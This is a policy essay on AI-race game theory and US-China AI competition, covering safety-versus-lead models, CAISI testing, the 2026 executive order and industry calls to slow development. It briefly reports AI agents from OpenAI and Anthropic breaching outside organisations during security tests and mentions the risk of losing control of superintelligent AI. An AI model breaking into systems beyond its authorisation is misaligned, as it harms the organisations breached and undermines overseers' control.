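Supporters of chip controls want to lengthen the American lead over China, while opponents of safety rules say the country can't give up any of it. Both assume that the size of a lead affects how careful the leader can be. Several researchers have studied this link with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In their simplest model, a leader that underestimates its lead takes unnecessary risks.

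### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

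A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its chance of success is then also just under s − Δ, so overtaking pays only if

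s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ ÷ e.

The highest level of safety the leader can choose without losing is therefore Δ ÷ e, or total safety if Δ is at least as large as e. If the leader is any more careful, the follower will win by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give this result without the intermediate steps. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a more general model.

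With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can set safety at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. These numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates of the danger from any real AI system.

Doubling the enmity has the same effect as halving the lead. At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows safety of only 0.2. Beliefs about what China would do with powerful AI can therefore matter as much as beliefs about how close it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind, and compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

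### When the leader is mistaken

Teams in the original model may not know a team's capability, but they never hold false beliefs about it. A simple extension allows mistaken beliefs by having the leader set its safety according to the lead it thinks it has. Suppose that e is 0.5, the true lead is 0.2 and the follower knows this.

| Lead the leader believes it has | Safety it chooses | Winner | Chance of disaster |
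|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Follower | 60% to 80% |

A leader that overestimates how close the follower is raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80% and gains nothing, because it would have won anyway. Exaggerating China's progress could cause this kind of harm.

It is also dangerous for the leader to overestimate its lead. A leader that believes its lead is 0.3 takes so much care that the follower can overtake it. If the follower sees this, it needs to cut its safety only to just under 0.4. But if the follower expects the leader to judge the gap correctly, it will already have cut its safety to 0.2, and it wins with an 80% chance of disaster. The model therefore supports accurate estimates of the gap over reassuring ones.

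### Turning the lead into months

A lead of 0.2 in the model is a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. This makes it possible to restate the formula in months. If total safety would delay a developer by D months and its lead is L months, it can afford safety of

L ÷ (D × e), up to a maximum of 1.

The best Chinese models are about four to eight months behind the best US models on most measures. Even with enmity at its maximum of 1, a developer four months ahead could achieve total safety without falling behind if that took four months or less. If it took a year, a four-month lead would allow a third of total safety and an eight-month lead would allow two-thirds.

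Scott Alexander estimated that state safety laws would cause a two-day delay, which is negligible compared with the US lead over China. The size of that lead matters far more if safety requires years of research into controlling systems more capable than people. Nobody knows how long that research would take, so measuring the lead more precisely would not be enough to show whether the US could finish the research before China caught up.

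The formula also supports protecting the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that Trump's administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would pursue the goals people intend. In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it. Real companies could use the extra months to build a more capable model, so chip controls make AI safer only if something leads developers to use the time for precautions.

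### The rival at home

When more than two teams race, Δ is the leader's margin over the team in second place. For most of 2026, that team has been another American company. Suppose the American runner-up is 0.05 behind and the best Chinese developer is 0.2 behind, with e = 0.5 for both. The American runner-up then limits the leader's safety to 0.1, whereas the limit would be 0.4 if the Chinese developer were the only rival.

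In another extension of the model, a rule that held all American developers to the same precautions would stop them from undercutting one another. They could then raise their safety to 0.4 before it became worthwhile for the Chinese developer to overtake. Even if the American and Chinese developers' enmity towards each other were 1, the Americans could reach 0.2, twice the level without the rule. Domestic regulation would then make AI safer while the country kept its lead, provided the gap with China was wider than the gaps between American companies.

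### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can increase the danger. They assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A higher μ means that skill counts for more in the race and corner-cutting for less. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
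|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If they know both capabilities, two strong teams that discover they are nearly level will also cut corners on safety, which can make disaster more likely. But knowing both can be safer when enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) are low. With e and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if teams know both capabilities and 78% if they know only their own.

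These results assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If one team's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is what they call decisiveness. A team ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

In the paper's main example, knowing both teams' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when m is above about 6. Below that, knowing both is safer, because cutting corners only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, and a team that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

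Whether CAISI should publish how close China is to the US in AI depends on what kind of race the two countries are in. If a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world, news of a narrow gap might push both sides to take more risks. If AI is more like an ordinary industry, good public measurements should make everyone more careful.

People in a laboratory behave somewhat as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Volunteers in a game have far less at stake than companies or governments, but the results suggest that believing they are losing can be enough to change how much risk people take.

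### Assumptions that may fail

The original model has a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *The Great AI Game*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, similarly calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post". But so far, companies in both countries have sold their models side by side, and any of them could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

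The model also assumes that making AI safer always slows its development, as does a later model in *To regulate or not* (2019). In *AI Arms Race*, a LessWrong discussion of the first model, a commenter objects that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. An AI agent that deletes its customers' files, for example, is both unsafe and hard to sell. The objection is persuasive for everyday reliability, but much less so for tests of whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, since few customers would notice if a developer skipped those tests.

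Finally, the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals who trusted one another could agree to take more precautions than competition would allow. A deal to share the gains would also help by lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to one such proposal, under which companies would promise in advance to share very large profits. Proposals to slow AI development by agreement rely on the same logic.

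### The missile gap

Writers on AI often cite the Cold War as evidence of what false beliefs about a rival can do. For example, *A Race to Extinction*, in Harvard International Review, compares American fears of Soviet superiority in the late 1950s with today's perceived AI race.

In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

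American spy satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, helped show that the belief in a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles was wrong. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev had hoped a show of strength would discourage the Americans from competing, but they built faster, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000.

About 96% of those missiles came after the Americans had learned that they were ahead. Missiles take years to order and build, so the false belief may have started programmes that were hard to stop, but it can't by itself explain why the build-up continued for four more years. The episode is also better evidence about spending than about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the American strategy risky, but they do not identify any precaution that the Americans skipped.

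Their account of the first atomic bomb fits the model better. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The team showed that this was very unlikely, but some members remained worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the project's haste partly to uncertainty about how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But as with the missiles, correcting the belief did not end the behaviour it had encouraged. The project went on taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to a book by Daniel Ellsberg that they cite.

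Claims about Chinese AI are easier to check today than Soviet missile counts were in 1957, because testers can run DeepSeek's open-weight models themselves. For unreleased models and hidden stocks of chips, outsiders still have to infer what exists from indirect evidence, as they did with the missiles.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In the models, enmity and decisiveness are fixed, but people can change one another's minds about both. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, published a similar warning that the perception of a race would prompt countries to rush out unsafe systems. More recently, contributors to an essay collection from Cambridge argued that the race framing is powerful more because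 it can become self-fulfilling than because it is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put the disagreement in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. They object that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. How much this matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 1 if only its rival does. Racing gains it one point whatever the rival does, but it loses two points if the rival joins in. If racing makes the rival more likely to race by a probability p, the net gain is

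1 − 2p.

With these payoffs, racing backfires if p is more than a half. Someone who thinks Beijing will race regardless will put p near zero.

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's article makes the same case, but it draws on his work.

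The main objection is that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree, writing that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the historian Niall Ferguson sees two arms races under way, one between a few companies and one between the United States and China. Gentler language in Washington would not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from competing. But people can believe in the race without wanting fewer safety rules. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), Ferguson calls for Cold War-style arms control.

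China's behaviour so far suggests that it responds more to American actions than to statements. Beijing gave AGI little weight in its plans even after the US declared a race in its AI Action Plan, but it responded to the chip controls by pushing its companies to use Chinese chips.

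## Safety testing and calls to slow down, 2026

Most of the rules that opponents attacked with the China argument would have delayed American developers by days or weeks. In 2026 some of those developers proposed slowing development of their most capable models, which could mean a much longer delay. By then the federal government had a programme for testing such models, but participation was voluntary.

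### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Under Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the AI Safety Institute, a new part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

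The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out CAISI's new tasks. CAISI would test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

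Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw the renaming as a turn from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as a new name for the same core mission. MacKenzie was closer to the truth about the tests, because the government kept examining models for weapons risks. But Carvao was right that the purpose had shifted, since the office that tests American models for danger now also measures how close China is to the US in AI and argues against foreign rules.

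In May 2026 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, which CAISI renegotiated to fit Trump's priorities.

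DualChem, a recent test that Scale AI worked on with CAISI, shows the kind of danger CAISI looks for. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The danger of a model helping someone poison people does not depend on how far China is behind in AI.

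CAISI is small and has had an unsettled year. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November. By then it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

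The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money.

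CAISI produced one of the most careful public estimates of the capability gap between US and Chinese AI, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. If CAISI does not publish later results, officials can make claims about Chinese models that nobody outside the government can check.

### The order of June 2026

Trump gave a larger role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and cyber defence. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies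 that run critical infrastructure. The partners can then use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The White House had nearly signed a similar order in late May but abruptly postponed the signing after inviting AI executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies the government's time limit as the main difference. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

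These periods can be compared with the American lead. Suppose that the whole review is added to every release and that Chinese developers do not wait at all. With a lead of four to eight months, the remaining lead is:

| Review period | From a four-month lead | From an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (some industry officials) | 3.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 30 days (signed order) | 3 months | 7 months |
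| 90 days (May draft) | 1 month | 5 months |

The China argument was therefore much stronger against the May draft than against the order Trump signed. Even the 90 days would probably have set companies back less than the table suggests, because government testers can work while a company does its own tests, and the company can keep training its next model and using the finished one internally.

Outsiders know little about how the system works in practice. The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

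The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. That would keep secrecy where it is needed, but would take somewhat longer.

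### A bill to make testing compulsory

No federal law requires a developer to let the government test a model before release. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to check for catastrophic risks, but lets them do the checking themselves.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's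 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

This is close to the prior approval that Sam Altman called "disastrous" in 2025. The deadline partly addresses his objection by limiting the delay to about two months, even if officials are slow. That delay would still use up half of a four-month lead if companies could do nothing useful while they waited.

Gottheimer takes the rivalry with China seriously, and another of his bills would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices. He supports compulsory testing because he thinks that voluntary tests cannot protect national security and that outside testing organisations lack the clearances to replace the government.

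### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

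The reasoning resembles that of the race models, in which a developer can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If Anthropic stopped while an equally capable but less careful company continued, the world would still get the dangerous model, and Anthropic would have less influence over how developers handle it.

This condition also depends on American developers. They include Anthropic's nearest rivals, so Anthropic could lack a significant lead even if every Chinese developer were years behind.

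If other companies copy the policy and several developers are nearly level, none of them will have the lead that would allow it to pause. But competition puts the most pressure on safety when developers are this close, and only an agreement or a law could then make them all slow down.

### "We need to pace the frontier"

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

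People inside the industry then called for a slowdown. Employees wrote a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes the three steps he proposed. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else.

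Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries. His essay is compatible with that view if pacing means slowing somewhat while staying ahead. The evaluators require nothing from China. If American companies coordinated and Chinese companies did not join, the United States would lose some of its lead, so coordination depends on the lead being large enough to spare some. Only global cooperation would require Beijing's agreement.

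Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. A matching promise mainly solves the problem of competition between American companies, since each gives up less when the other does the same. It implies that America could allow a few outside inspectors without losing its lead over China. Altman had told senators 16 months earlier that the lead was "not a huge amount of time", but also that some policy was good.

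Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. In an essay a month earlier, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he had stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". On this view, China will take advantage of any American slowdown, and a company can deal with a risky model by itself. Meta's delay shows that a company can do so voluntarily, but others might not if a competitor were about to release something better.

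In September posts that Rendall and colleagues also quote, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was ahead of China and would stay ahead. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

In late 2025 Trump had warned that China would easily catch up unless Washington overrode state AI laws. His later confidence that the US will stay ahead weakens his case against slowing down, because a country that is sure of its lead has room for some caution. He could still argue that the first country to reach some decisive point will win the whole race, so giving up any part of a lead is too risky. But he would need evidence that such a point exists and is near.

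### The White House accord

Three days after refusing to slow AI development, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. ABC News noted in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

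The accord calls for better supervision but doesn't call for slower development. Six companies with strong reasons to protect their lead accepted outside audits, even though opponents of regulation had warned that such audits would be a burden. The companies either expect the audits to take little time or expect to be able to keep them light. A legal duty would make it harder to keep them light, which may be one reason for companies to prefer a promise.

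Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a stricter version on 7 October. Under her proposal, NIST would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would have to confirm that a developer met them before it released such a system. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted that she could return as the committee's chair if her party won the Senate, which it did in November.

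### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Trump and Zuckerberg's position is strongest against a long slowdown by America alone. If American developers have a six-month lead and stop for three months, they resume three months ahead. If they stop for a year, they resume six months behind, unless Chinese developers also slow down because they relied on copying American models.

Supporters of this position can also argue that slowing American AI development only postpones the danger if a Chinese company will publish an equally capable open-weight model within months.

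The best objection is that the postponement can be valuable. Trump's June order depends on this idea, because it gives the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids time to fix their software before a powerful hacking model spreads. A lead of several months helps safety most if someone uses it this way. The objection is weaker for dangers that no one can patch in that time, such as a system that its makers cannot control. Building such a system first would not protect the United States. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end with humanity losing control of AI, in which case it would matter little which country had been ahead.

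### Can chip controls pay for a slowdown?

Others want to extend the lead and then use it. Amodei has supported both chip controls and, since September, slower development. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy". In Transformer's summary, a group of democracies would advance quickly and keep crucial chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies, or else confront them with a superior military.

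By a rough estimate, the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong would have moved Chinese developers forward by three months if their computing power was growing fivefold a year. If export controls kept those chips out of use, American developers could slow down by up to three months without losing ground. The gain is temporary because Huawei's output is growing. Trump also suggested in November that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

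The most serious objection is that the chip controls may prevent the cooperation a longer slowdown needs. Former Biden officials cited by The Korea Times said that Chinese officials at AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024 tied progress to the removal of the controls. Beijing has good reason to distrust an offer of joint restraint from people who also plan to use their lead to change China's system of government.

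The two policies have proved partly compatible. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI safety in New York, and according to the US trade representative, who was there, nobody raised export controls. But those talks produced only a way to communicate about incidents. Agreeing to slow down would be much harder for China, because it would have to accept second place while America kept the export controls that helped put it there.

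### Could both countries slow down together?

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with China, and to avoid provoking China into a race it does not yet seem determined to run. If both countries slowed by the same amount, their relative positions would not change.

The difficulty is that one side might secretly carry on. Suppose that both stop, the American lead is L months, and China keeps developing for t months before American inspectors notice. The lead then shrinks to

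L − t.

If the United States led by six months and took two months to detect Chinese cheating on a pause, it would still be four months ahead when it resumed development. It could therefore accept somewhat slow inspections. If the United States cheated for the same two months, China would fall from six months behind to eight. This suggests that China needs strong verification even more than the United States does, although American politicians usually worry about Chinese cheating.

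Chip controls leave China further behind. The longer US lead (L) lets Washington tolerate weaker inspections, but it also makes a freeze less attractive to Beijing.

Checking compliance would be hard. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Inspectors could count chips more easily than abilities, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Yet Moonshot built Kimi K2.5, a much better model than GPT-4, with far less computing power. Under a limit on computing power, both sides could still improve their models through better methods, so the negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

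American chips could also help with verification, because Nvidia can build in software that reports their location. Such software could track fewer of China's chips as the country replaces Nvidia's with Huawei's. Beijing would then have to let foreigners inspect its own chips, and Washington would have to give foreign inspectors similar access to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither government has publicly agreed to such inspections.

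Sceptics can reasonably doubt that such a treaty will exist in time, but the two governments can cooperate without first agreeing to slow down. They began with accident notification, which requires much less trust than a slowdown.

### From Sanders's panel to Shenzhen

At a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists earlier in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent from Vermont, called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

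By September, Bessent was holding official talks with China on AI, although his remark implied that talking to Chinese experts helps China set the standard. The Wall Street Journal had reported the week after the panel that the two governments were considering such talks, with Bessent leading the American side. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

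An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. Cantwell wants a secure line for this purpose, like the Cold War "red phone". By November, the two governments had agreed in principle to explore a channel, but its scope and operation remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

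Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new limits on rented chips. Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the limits, but its official account of the meeting did not mention them. In that account, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control.

American accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI were more specific but less consistent:

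- Trump told the assembled Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, CNA reports.
- Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in AI's military decisions, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
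- Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Trump can oppose global regulation and still favour a deal between two countries. Joint guardrails are harder to reconcile with his version of the China argument, which is that safety rules would burden only America. That objection would be much weaker if China accepted the same rules, and would then depend on whether China kept to them.

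Guo Shan of Hutong Research, an advisory firm, told CNA that the chances of AI safety talks had probably fallen since the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips, because the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to" in a divided administration. Bessent, for example, leads the American side on AI safety but has also pushed for tougher chip controls. He sat beside Trump in Shenzhen days after his department helped draft the new limits, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

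The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump has said Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda by July and that sources called the summit a good backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi. The two leaders will have little time afterwards to turn their guardrails into written commitments before other disputes return. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more confrontational once the new Congress meets that month.
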